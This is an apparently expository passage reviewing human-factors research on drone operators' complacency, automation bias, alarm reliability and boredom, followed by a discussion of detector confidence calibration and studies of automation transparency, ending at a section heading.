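Complacency and automation bias can produce the same accident, so the most useful experiments test each with a different kind of failure. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had people use a decision aid that worked correctly many times, then gave either wrong advice or none. Wrong advice tests whether people follow the aid against other evidence, while missing advice tests whether they were checking for themselves. The first failure is especially important because people who have seen one failure will expect another.

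### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments, with 40 participants in total, that made complacency measurable. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps to manage fuel, while a computer monitored four engine gauges.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described this design in detail, with results from 24 people. In each ten-minute block, 16 faults moved a gauge's pointer away from its normal position. The computer corrected most of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

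The computer's reliability was constant for one group. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of these people and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other group, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, and the computer caught no faults in the last 20 minutes.

After four blocks, people monitoring a computer whose reliability varied caught more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. People monitoring a computer with constant reliability caught far fewer, and the difference was significant from the second block onwards. This agrees with the 1993 paper, in which the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. When the computer stopped working completely, the constant-reliability group improved but never matched the variable-reliability group, even though it now faced 16 uncorrected faults in ten minutes.

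Rarity alone doesn't explain these misses. In the constant group, people whose computer missed seven faults per block did not detect a significantly larger share of them than people whose computer missed two. By the looking rule, the people with the worse computer had much more reason to look, because their gauges showed a fault for up to 12 per cent of the time, compared with up to 3 per cent for the others. They don't seem to have adjusted enough. But these subgroups were small, so a moderate difference between them could easily have gone undetected.

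Declining vigilance also explains little by itself. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when monitoring the gauges was participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. They missed more failures when they had other tasks to do at the same time.

The researchers told participants to focus on the two manual tasks, but also told them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed. Participants who neglected the gauges were therefore partly following instructions. Both groups heard the same instructions, so this can't explain the difference between them, but it makes the low detection rate a poor estimate of how often a drone operator with different priorities would miss a fault. The automation was also far less reliable than a working autopilot. The researchers expected the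 problem to persist at 99 per cent reliability or more, but did not test this.

### Losing track of the task

After people notice a failure, they still have to recover from it. Endsley and Esin Kiris measured this recovery in their 1995 paper *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, software that draws recommendations from stored rules. Their control ranged from making every decision themselves to watching the system decide, and intermediate levels included approving or vetoing its choice. Then the system failed, and they had to decide alone.

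In Endsley and Kiris's study, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. Full automation did the most harm, and arrangements that kept people involved in the decisions did less. People who had only watched could perceive the information displayed, but they understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. If they are right, better displays will not fully solve the problem, because operators may see everything but not work out what it means until they have to make a decision.

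The evidence covers how long participants took to decide after a failure they knew about. A delay of a few seconds might not matter when a drone is cruising at 10,000 feet, but during a landing it could use up all the time available to intervene.

Endsley and David Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) partly confirmed and partly complicated these results. Thirty people performed a more demanding control task, sharing the work with a computer in various ways, and the automation failed several times. While the automation was working, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions. When it failed, those who had stopped carrying out actions themselves recovered less well. Situation awareness, however, was higher when the computer selected the options. Awareness and recovery are related, but improving one does not necessarily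 improve the other, so designers should test both.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

Because people are poor at watching displays that rarely change, Bainbridge recommended alarms, and even alarms that warn when another alarm has failed. But an alarm can miss a problem or sound when there is none. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens showed in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006) that these two errors affect drone operators differently. In two experiments, 32 and 24 people, some of them licensed pilots, flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring its gauges. An imperfect automatic aid warned them about system failures.

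Dixon and Wickens distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not checking the gauges while it is silent. When aids gave many false alarms, people handled system failures less well because they had learned to doubt the warning. When aids missed many failures, people watched the gauges for themselves and did worse at their other tasks. An aid that misses failures can therefore improve how well people monitor the gauges while making them worse at tasks such as searching for survivors.

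However, in a 2007 experiment with Jason McCarley, Dixon and Wickens found that false alarms harmed both compliance and reliance, while misses mainly affected reliance. False alarms did more harm overall. They are also easier to notice, because each one interrupts the operator, whereas the operator may be unaware of a miss.

False alarms are hard to avoid when faults are rare. Suppose an alarm detects 95 per cent of faults and wrongly sounds on 1 per cent of checks when there is no fault. If one check in 10,000 coincides with a fault, the alarm will sound about 101 times in 10,000 checks, and about one of those alarms will be real. An operator may ignore the real alarm after learning, correctly, that almost all alarms are false.

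Wickens and Dixon compared results from 20 studies of diagnostic aids in 2007 and found that people tended to do worse with an aid than without it when its reliability was below about 70 per cent. This threshold is an average across different tasks, so designers can't use it to decide how reliable a particular engine warning must be. It also doesn't account for how serious each error would be. A 90 per cent reliable alarm might be excellent for finding lost hikers but unacceptable for detecting an engine fire.

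### Hours with little to do

Many drone missions are long and quiet, unlike most laboratory sessions, which are short and busy. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Mary Cummings and colleagues studied quiet conditions by having participants supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The researchers recorded whether participants were attending to the screen, dividing their attention or doing something else.

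On average, participants were distracted for almost half their time, and they became less able to stay focused on the task as the session went on. The best performer stayed attentive for most of the session, but the person in second place, only 1 per cent behind, was distracted for almost a third of it. He looked back at the screen periodically and did just enough to help the automation when necessary.

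This result weakens the idea that performance depends simply on how much attention an operator pays. Regular brief checks can be enough if nothing urgent happens between them, but they work less well for faults that need a quick response. An operator who looks away for two minutes will be too late for a failure like the one at White Waltham, where the drone crashed after 11 seconds. The simulation also alerted operators when certain events needed their help, and a fault that produces no alert would be harder to catch. The example is only one person in the group, so it does not show that every distracted operator has a good strategy.

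To judge whether an operator is unsafe, a manager can compare the longest gap between the operator's checks with the shortest window in which the operator would have to act. Boredom alone isn't enough to judge by.

### Two experiments on drone operation

*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Army tested its drone operators' responses to unreliable automation. Twenty-two qualified operators of the Shadow and Gray Eagle drones each flew a one-hour mission in an Army simulator. They controlled the camera, searched a crowded area for one important target, and checked alerts from software meant to recognise armoured vehicles. The software was right 90 per cent of the time for 11 operators and 70 per cent for the other 11, and its errors were false alerts.

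The researchers expected a large difference in trust between the groups, but two standard questionnaires showed no significant difference. (The published test value for one of them, 3.0, would be highly significant, but the accompanying p-value of 0.77 fits 0.30, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place.) The groups did differ on two individual questions. Operators of the better system thought it more consistent and were more willing to believe it over themselves when unsure.

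The study was too small to show that professionals ignore reliability. The team planned for 34 participants but lost many to COVID-19 restrictions. With 11 people in each group, the study had only about a 60 per cent chance of detecting even the large effect they expected. They estimated the observed effect at less than 0.2 standard deviations, which would take almost 400 people in each group to detect reliably.

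Tiredness may also have mattered. The operators arrived at about 6 p.m. after starting their day at 5:30 a.m. Those who felt most tired distinguished most strongly between the good and bad systems, though one might expect tired people to trust any help they can get. But the researchers split 22 people into two reliability groups and three levels of tiredness, which leaves fewer than four people per combination on average. The published boundaries for those levels also omit scores between 2 and 3 on the 0-to-4 scale. The finding is worth testing again but is too weak to use for scheduling shifts.

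The experiment provides little evidence about missed failures. The published results cover what operators said about the software, not how well they caught its errors. Operators had to confirm or reject each alert, so the task concerned compliance and hardly tested whether they would notice a vehicle that the software had missed. Operators can also trust automation too little. The Army researchers mention Shadow operators who refuse to use a highly reliable automatic landing system and land by hand, which involves a long checklist and more chances for error.

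*The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance, Workload* (2025), published in the journal *Drones*, instead examines how well people cope once automation has stopped working. Researchers at Beijing Jiaotong University recruited 20 students and analysed data from 19. The students were not drone operators and did not fly a drone. They performed an updated version of the task set that Parasuraman's group had used, with a radio task added. They always did the tracking task by hand, while automation normally handled the other tasks.

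Each person completed ten six-minute trials. Across nine of them, the researchers varied how often the automation stopped (for one, two or three one-minute periods) and how much of it stopped (gauge monitoring alone, gauge monitoring and radio, or both plus fuel). In the other trial, nothing failed.

More frequent and more extensive failures both worsened tracking, increased workload and lowered trust, but these effects did not grow steadily. Trust fell after a single one-minute failure and did not fall significantly further after two or three. Tracking worsened between one and two failures, then levelled off. The extent of the failure had the largest effect on trust, with a Kendall's W of 0.51. Kendall's W runs from 0, when participants show no common pattern, to 1, when they all rank the conditions in the same order.

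The researchers propose that failures increased workload by reducing trust, and they recommend raising trust to protect operators from overload. But participants rated trust and workload together at the end of each trial, so the study can't show which affected the other. Someone who has just struggled through three tasks at once may trust the system less because the work was hard. Raising trust without improving the automation could also make people check it less.

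The study found no significant effect on situation awareness, and suggested that short, unconnected laboratory tasks might not reveal one. Automation stopped for up to half of a six-minute trial, so students had little time to lose track of anything. The results are therefore evidence of how sudden extra work impairs performance, but provide almost no evidence about failures that follow many uneventful hours.

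### Does more automation make failures worse?

Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). They found that as automation took over more of a task, performance improved in normal conditions and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness declined and people performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

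The harm seemed most likely to appear where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. On the flood drone, this is the step from marking shapes that look like survivors to proposing where to drop the raft. An operator who only accepts or rejects a proposed drop point can skip much of the thinking about wind, water and distance that choosing one requires.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged how far this applies in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They tested licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear plant's control room and did not find the expected trade-off. Their result matters because studies in this area rarely test trained people doing something close to their real job.

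Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the nuclear study had not properly tested the trade-off. A fair test needs extra automation that clearly helps in normal conditions and then fails in a way that operators must handle. If the automation gave little help, people would have little reason to depend on it. This objection weakens the study as evidence against the trade-off, but it does not show that the trade-off exists in control rooms.

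Differences in the work could explain both sets of results. Laboratory participants often watch unrelated gauges, where a failure produces one small clue for a few seconds. In a power plant, a fault usually disturbs several related readings, and colleagues may notice what one operator misses. Plant operators also bring years of training to the simulator, while a student in a laboratory study may have practised for less than an hour.

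Laboratory and simulator studies may both underestimate how many people would miss a failure on an ordinary night shift. Parasuraman's participants met at least two failures every ten minutes, which constantly reminded them that the computer was imperfect. A working drone operator may go years without one, so the first failure should be more surprising than those in the laboratory. Professionals in a simulator also expect trouble, because simulator sessions are designed to include it.

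Small samples are another reason for caution. Realistic simulations are expensive, so researchers can usually test only a few crews. Because crews differ widely in how they work, these studies may miss a moderate effect. Experiments with students can use larger samples and detect smaller effects, but their tasks may not resemble the job.

Drone studies don't settle the dispute. In the ship-avoidance experiment described earlier, participants answered fewer questions correctly after flying with more automation, though the questions differed. In Williams's simulated control station, people with more automation responded to failures just as fast as people with less. Drone crews resemble plant operators in their training, but like the laboratory participants, they often depend on one screen with few independent clues. A manufacturer should therefore assume that more automation may slow recovery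 from failures until tests of its aircraft with trained crews show otherwise.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Varying the automation's reliability greatly improved monitoring in the experiment by Parasuraman's group, but nobody can responsibly do this on a real aircraft, because it would mean making a good autopilot worse. Bainbridge had already warned against adding artificial computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Dixon and Wickens's results give another reason to avoid this, since people who distrust an aid spend time watching it that they need for other work. The experiment is more useful as a warning that operators may check a system too little when its performance never seems to change.

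Exposing people to failures in training is more practical, and the evidence for it is better than for most remedies. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to control a simulated process with a fault-diagnosis aid. Those who saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify its advice than those who did not. The researchers measured complacency directly by comparing what people checked with what they needed to check. Even so, checking often remained incomplete, and people who check more information can still miss errors.

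Practice with failures may also improve diagnosis. *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance, Workload* cites a simulated lunar landing in which instrument-rated pilots identified failures better as they experienced more of them. It is less certain that the improvement lasts through months without a failure. Bainbridge pointed out that simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so training should teach general ways of investigating a problem as well as responses to familiar ones. For example, a Watchkeeper crew could have practised asking what else a repeated warning might mean, even before anybody knew that a false landing in cloud was possible.

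Periodic manual control also has some direct support. Bainbridge suggested a short hands-on period in every shift. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a similar idea by giving the gauge-monitoring task back to participants for ten minutes in the middle of a session. Participants had detected few of the automation's failures before this, but afterwards they detected significantly more than people whose automation had stayed on throughout.

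Handing tasks back and forth needn't be disruptive. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues switched tasks between manual and automatic control every ten minutes and found no lasting loss of performance when people resumed control. They did find that participants were mediocre supervisors of the automated tasks, reporting only 25 to 50 per cent of its deliberate small errors when asked afterwards. (Systems that decide for themselves when to hand tasks back belong with the supervision of many drones.)

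With real drones, it is hard to choose what to practise. Nobody can fly a Global Hawk by hand, so its crew would gain more from practising how to replan a route or work out a safe approach height without the computer's suggestion. Practising manual landings with a Shadow puts the aircraft at risk, so a simulator would be safer. The short benefit found in the laboratory also does not show how often crews must repeat such practice.

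Shorter watches are the oldest remedy, but there is little direct evidence from drone operation that they work. Mackworth's results support rotating people who must search a screen for faint, rare signals. But Parasuraman's participants missed failures within 20 minutes when they were busy, so a half-hour limit would not have protected them. In Cummings's experiment, some people coped well for much longer. To test whether shorter watches help, researchers would need to assign drone crews to different watch lengths and count the faults they miss, instead of measuring only how bored or tired they feel.

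Rotating operators also takes extra staff time. If an incoming operator needs 15 minutes alongside the outgoing one, half-hour watches require 45 minutes of work for every 30 minutes of cover, or 50 per cent more. Two-hour watches require 12.5 per cent more. Without the overlap, the new operator would start with poor knowledge of the flight, which makes a sudden takeover difficult.

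## Automation that hides its reasons or overstates its confidence

Operators who look at the screen at the right moment can still decide wrongly if the software gives them poor grounds for judging its advice. Suppose the flood drone marks a shape in the water and labels it "person, 95%". The operator may be unable to see why the software marked it (opacity), and the 95% figure may be too high (overconfidence).

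Fixing one of these problems doesn't necessarily fix the other. The display could add that the shape is warm and moving, which would give the operator something to check. But the number would still be too high, and the extra detail might make it more convincing. If the developers instead corrected the number to 28 per cent, the operator would know that most such alerts are wrong, but not whether this one is a survivor or a cow.

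### What a confidence score should mean

A detector is a program that finds objects in images, and it usually gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors working in unfamiliar settings, a prediction with a score of 0.8 should be correct about 80 per cent of the time. In symbols,

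P(correct | score = s) = s for every score s

To test this, researchers sort detections into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share that was correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − average score_b|

where n_b is the number of detections in group b and N is the total. Suppose a detector gives 600 objects a score of 0.9 and is right about 480 of them, and gives 400 objects a score of 0.6 and is right about 240. The scores of 0.6 are accurate, but only 80 per cent of the objects with a score of 0.9 are correct, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. That looks small, but the whole error is in the high scores, which an operator is most likely to act on.

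A confidence score can be calibrated and still not help anyone choose which alert to check first. A detector that gave every alert the same score, equal to its overall success rate, would be perfectly calibrated. Researchers therefore also measure how well a system separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) tested whether a measure of missing evidence could pick out the errors of software that looks for drones in camera images. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the measure scored 0.960 across all detections but only 0.714 on cropped images of the detected objects.

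Calibration covers only the objects that a detector marks. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of tiny people in infrared drone images, cites Kuzucu and colleagues' criticism that the usual way of evaluating calibration neglects missed objects. A detector could have perfectly calibrated confidence scores for the ten survivors it finds and still miss an eleventh.

### How a 95 per cent detector produces 28 per cent alerts

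A detector looking for rare targets can give mostly false alerts, like the alarm for rare faults in the previous section. In an invented example, only 2 per cent of the objects a detector examines in a flooded valley are people. It detects 95 per cent of the people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else, so most of its alerts are false.

| Out of 10,000 objects | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
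| 200 people | 190 | 10 |
| 9,800 other objects | 490 | 9,310 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 |

Of the 680 alerts, 190 are real. By Bayes' rule,

P(person | alert) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

An operator who sees "95%" beside an alert will probably conclude that there is a 95 per cent chance the detector has found a person, and would expect about 646 of the 680 alerts to be real. The manufacturer could defend the label because the detector finds 95 per cent of people and classifies 95 per cent of all objects correctly, but neither figure is the probability that a given alert is right.

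A label reading "about 3 in 10 alerts like this are people" would be more useful. If checking the alert takes a 30-second detour, a 28 per cent chance of finding a survivor is well worth it, but the operator might want a closer look before dropping the only raft. To make 95 per cent of alerts correct in this valley, the developers would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

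The label might even have been accurate when the developers tested it. If half the objects in their test images were people, 95 per cent of the alerts would have been correct, or odds of 19 to 1. When targets become rarer but look the same, the odds change as follows:

odds in the field = odds in the test × (target odds in the field / target odds in the test)

Here the formula gives odds of 19 × (2/98) / (50/50) ≈ 0.39, which is again a probability of 28 per cent. At an evacuation point where 20 per cent of the objects are people, the same detector's alerts would be right 83 per cent of the time. A search team could use this formula to correct the label, but it would have to estimate how many people are out there, which is partly what the flight is meant to find out.

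### How detectors lose their calibration

A detector's score can also be unreliable when a scene looks different from the training images. A learned detector converts patterns of pixels into a score, and developers adjust it during training until it gives high scores to the people in their images. This doesn't guarantee a low score for something the images never contained. Floating debris may look enough like a swimmer to score 0.95, while a real survivor blurred by fog may score only 0.2.

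*Generalization Under Scrutiny* describes how a detector's confidence scores may become too high or too low in a new setting. The error can differ between kinds of object, object sizes and parts of the image, so an operator can't correct the scores by subtracting the same amount from each. Calibration can worsen even when developers have successfully adapted the detector's internal features to the new setting.

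The standard repair is temperature scaling. If z is the detector's raw output, the adjusted score is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

where developers choose T using images with known answers. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. With T = 2, for example, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of three-dimensional detection outside aerial work, found that its uncorrected model was overconfident and that corrections of this general kind, applied after training, reduced the problem. But temperature scaling assumes that the images used to choose T resemble those the detector will meet. During a flood, nobody has a labelled set of images of that flood.

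Some detectors don't need the repair. The drone-spotting system in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* already had an ECE of 0.051. The researchers chose T on a separate set of images and got 0.626, which made the scores more extreme and raised the ECE slightly, to 0.058. The system tracked only objects scoring above 0.3, so the change also affected which objects it tracked. If its scores follow the formula above, an object now needed an original score of about 0.37 to be tracked. Tracking accuracy in colour video fell from 64.28 to 62.16.

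Small targets cause a different problem when researchers decide what counts as a correct detection. They usually compare the box drawn by the detector with the true one, dividing the area where the boxes overlap by the total area they cover together. If the detector's box is two pixels too far right and two pixels too low, the result for an object 60 pixels square is 0.88, which passes the common threshold of 0.5. For a person who appears only 6 pixels square, the result is 0.29, so the same error makes the detection count as wrong.

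*Correctness Metric Matters* argues that training a detector's confidence on such labels teaches it the wrong thing, and proposes a measure of distance between boxes that doesn't depend on the object's size. This is plausible, because a box that is two pixels off hardly matters to an operator looking for a survivor. Correcting the scores after training can still work well when the labels are sound. The paper cites Kuzucu and colleagues' finding that, on a standard set of everyday photographs, a simple correction of this kind gave a calibration error more than 7 points lower than a method built into the training did.

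These 2026 studies tested software on image collections. They show that a developer can't assume a drone's detector is overconfident, or that a correction made for one setting will work in another. The developer has to test the detector with the terrain, weather, height and targets it will meet.

### When low confidence becomes silence

A system can also use confidence scores in ways the operator never sees. Kline, Katole and colleagues (2025), in *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring*, describe software that warns a pilot before a drone frightens a herd into running. The software sounds an alert when the share of animals with their heads up passes a limit.

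The pilot sets the limit to suit the animals. Herds near research stations that were used to people could tolerate a limit of about 0.5, while herds with little experience of people needed one of about 0.2. The researchers replayed recordings of seven missions with a limit of 0.3. Animals ran in four of them, and the software detected rising alertness an average of 51 seconds before they ran. This is promising, but no pilot flew with the alerts, so the replay can't show that a pilot would have responded in time or that the animals would have stayed calm.

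To avoid false alarms, the software leaves out any animal whose behaviour it classifies with a confidence below 0.5. If three of eight animals have their heads up, the share is 0.375 and the alert sounds. But if the software leaves out two of those three, the share falls to one in six, or 0.17, and the alert does not sound. The display shows the model's confidence, but the system sends a specific warning only when every detection falls below the limit. A pilot could easily take the lack of an alert as evidence that the herd is calm, when it actually resulted from low-confidence classifications.

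### Showing what the software is doing and why

Transparency is meant to keep automation from hiding its reasons. Many experiments follow the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which US Army researchers published in 2014. Its three levels correspond to Endsley's perceiving, understanding and projecting. They might look like this on the flood drone:

| SAT level | What the display shows | Example |
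|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current actions, goals and plans | Flying to drop point B |
| 2 | Reasons | B is upstream of the survivor and clear of trees |
| 3 | Projected outcomes and uncertainty | The raft should reach the survivor in 40 seconds; the current may be faster than estimated |

An experiment on such a display can measure whether operators understand the situation better, trust the software more, or catch more of its errors in time to act. Researchers often discuss these outcomes together under headings such as "performance" or "calibrated trust", but one can improve while another gets worse.

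In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people direct a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, software proposed a preferred plan and a backup. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of each eight, outside information, such as a commander's intentions, made the preferred plan wrong, so someone who always accepted it would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time.

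Performance, trust and usability ratings rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. This was encouraging because earlier research had found that people used transparent systems better but worked harder and took longer. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, likewise concluded that more transparency does not necessarily increase workload.

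### Accepting good advice is easier than rejecting bad advice

A larger successor, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), separated those two abilities. In the study, 131 students each chose between two unmanned vehicles for 200 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, and allow for factors such as rain. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle.

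For half the missions, the display showed only the importance the software assigned to each criterion. For the other half, it also showed how the software had calculated each vehicle's scores and which conditions it had included. When the software left out rain, for instance, the screen showed evidence of the error, because the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the software's graph.

With the fuller display, participants accepted more of the correct advice, made correct decisions faster, reported less workload and trusted the software more. They did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice. An overall measure of accuracy still improved, which can hide this lack of improvement. Suppose a better display raises people's acceptance of correct advice from 80 to 90 per cent but leaves their acceptance of wrong advice at 40 per cent. Their sensitivity, the d′ used in the previous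 section, rises from 1.1 to 1.5.

Participants also became more inclined to agree with the software whether it was right or wrong. Two earlier experiments with unmanned vehicles had found the same shift, and a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues found a worse result, that people rejected wrong advice less often when transparency increased. These results suggest that an explanation can reassure people who don't check it.

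Seeing the reasons for automated advice can help people reject it when it is wrong. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 participants guided a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone while watching for hostile people. Software suggested 18 route changes over three half-hour missions, six of them wrong. Twenty participants saw only the suggestions, 20 also saw the reason for each, and 20 saw the suggestions, the reasons and how many hours old the information was.

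| Average per person | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Trust rating, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

When the automation gave no reasons for its suggestions, people accepted just over half of the wrong ones. Giving reasons reduced this to about a fifth. The number of correct suggestions that people rejected did not change significantly, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of every suggestion.

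The two experiments may have produced different results because the software's errors were easier to find in one than in the other. Participants in the convoy experiment could compare the software's reason with their commander's messages about activity along the route, while those choosing between vehicles had to check several calculations. Transparency is probably more useful when it gives the operator one claim to compare with separate evidence, but nobody has confirmed this by varying only the difficulty of checking in these tasks.

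The effect of giving reasons also depends on how much the operator already knows. In a second convoy experiment, participants could see possible dangers on both the current route and the suggested one. Wright and colleagues found that the software's reasons had little effect on how often these participants accepted wrong suggestions, and that differences between individuals mattered more.

### Trust is a poor substitute for catching errors

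In the first convoy experiment, the group that caught the most errors also gave the software the lowest trust rating. Its rating was significantly lower than that of the group shown the age of the information, but not significantly lower than that of the group given no reasons. The software was wrong a third of the time and didn't deserve high trust, so a designer who chose the display with the highest trust rating would have rejected the one whose users caught the most errors.

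People may also dislike information that helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated an interface for managing unmanned vehicles. When the display showed uncertainty, performance improved but usability appeared to fall. Chen and colleagues found that adding information about uncertainty did not raise trust any further, which may be a good result if the extra trust would have been undeserved.

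The aim is calibrated trust, in which people rely on a system about as much as its reliability warrants. User tests described in *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) found that people's trust in the software became better calibrated as transparency increased. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), giving people feedback on their trust calibration did not make them use the automation more accurately, nor did it add to the benefit of transparency.

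Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, point out that people also need to revise how much they rely on a system when its performance fluctuates or conflicts with other information. For example, an operator who has learned that the flood drone's detector works well over open fields has no good reason to trust it as much over a town full of floating rubbish.

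### When a confidence label changes the right decision

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots benefit from knowing a system's confidence at each moment. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the network's overall reliability. The other half also saw a graph of its current and past confidence.

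Pilots who received updates on the system's confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. The number of stalls reflects whether pilots corrected a bad decision in time, which a questionnaire about trust does not measure.

Showing the software's confidence had no overall benefit in the 2024 experiment with students. About half the participants saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, having learned that these meant 90 and 60 per cent. They used the labels, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. When the software was only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, took longer and felt busier.

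The difference most likely comes from how accurate the systems were when they reported low confidence. According to the 2024 paper, McGuirl and Sarter's system was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 per cent when it was low. The table below shows what two simple strategies would achieve with labels of each kind, if high and low confidence appeared equally often and there were only two possible choices.

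| | 2006 labels | 2024 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct when confidence is high | 89% | 90% |
| Advice correct when confidence is low | 25% | 60% |
| Correct decisions if the operator always accepts | 57% | 75% |
| Correct decisions if the operator rejects low-confidence advice | 82% | 65% |

Rejecting low-confidence advice helps a great deal with the 2006 labels, because only a quarter of that advice was right. Some of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots rejected all of it, which was a reasonable shortcut but meant losing the correct advice too. With the 2024 labels, rejecting low-confidence advice does harm, because following advice that is right 60 per cent of the time is better than doing the opposite, unless the operator can find out more.

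Whether an operator should follow advice can also depend on how much harm each mistake would do, as can the choice between approval and veto. An operator should reject advice that is only 60 per cent likely to be right if following wrong advice would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice. The operator could therefore be right to accept a detour but refuse to drop the raft, even if both recommendations carried the same label.

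Labels may also help more when operators have other tasks, as drone pilots usually do. The 2024 paper cites studies in which graded alarms, such as "potentially too high" as well as "too high", improved performance. Participants in those studies were doing another task at the same time, and the grades may have helped them decide when checking was worth interrupting it.

All these results depend on labels that were roughly accurate. Students in the 2024 experiment rejected wrong advice less often when the software's confidence was high. So if a detector has lost its calibration and gives high scores to its mistakes, labels could make operators accept more of those mistakes.

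### Too much explanation and too little time

In the convoy experiment, adding the age of the information seems to have undone much of the benefit of giving reasons. People accepted an average of 2.65 wrong suggestions, compared with 1.14 when they saw the reasons without the age. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because people who know that a report is four hours old can't tell from its age whether it is still true.

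The earlier advice to mark old readings on a ground station still holds, because a designer can work out how wrong an old height reading might be. The convoy display would probably have been more useful if it had shown how quickly each kind of report went out of date.

Several explanations at once can be harder to use than one. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, asked 26 students to watch recordings of simulated missions in which drones explained their actions. A drone might report that it was flying lower and slower because of mist. When several events happened together, 83 per cent of the students could not understand or check all of them.

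The researchers moved the relevant video frames into the explanation box so that people could check a claim without searching the screen. They also gave full explanations only when a drone's confidence in a decision was below a set level. For other decisions, a coloured border showed that the drone was acting by itself.

Omitting the detailed explanation when the drone's confidence is high gives the operator less to read, but it relies on well-calibrated confidence scores. In one of the recordings, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it. If its confidence had been high, the new design would have omitted the detailed explanation just when the operator needed it. A safer rule would also show the evidence for any irreversible action, however high the score.

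*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of the vehicle-choosing task in which participants could choose how much information to see. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. They asked for the fuller display on 41 per cent of missions, more often when they found a mission difficult but no more often when the decision was riskier. People may be able to tell when they need help with a problem but not when the software has made a mistake.

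Explanations also take time to read. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* compared decisions made in 25 seconds with decisions made in 12. When they had only 12 seconds, people used the automation's advice less accurately and felt busier. Transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from time pressure.

The convoy experiment couldn't measure this problem because the simulation paused while participants considered each suggestion, whereas the flood drone would keep flying. In the earlier storm example, looking back at the screen used 8 of the operator's 20 seconds. If reading and checking a reason took another 10 seconds, the operator would have 2 seconds for everything else.

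### When transparency is worth adding

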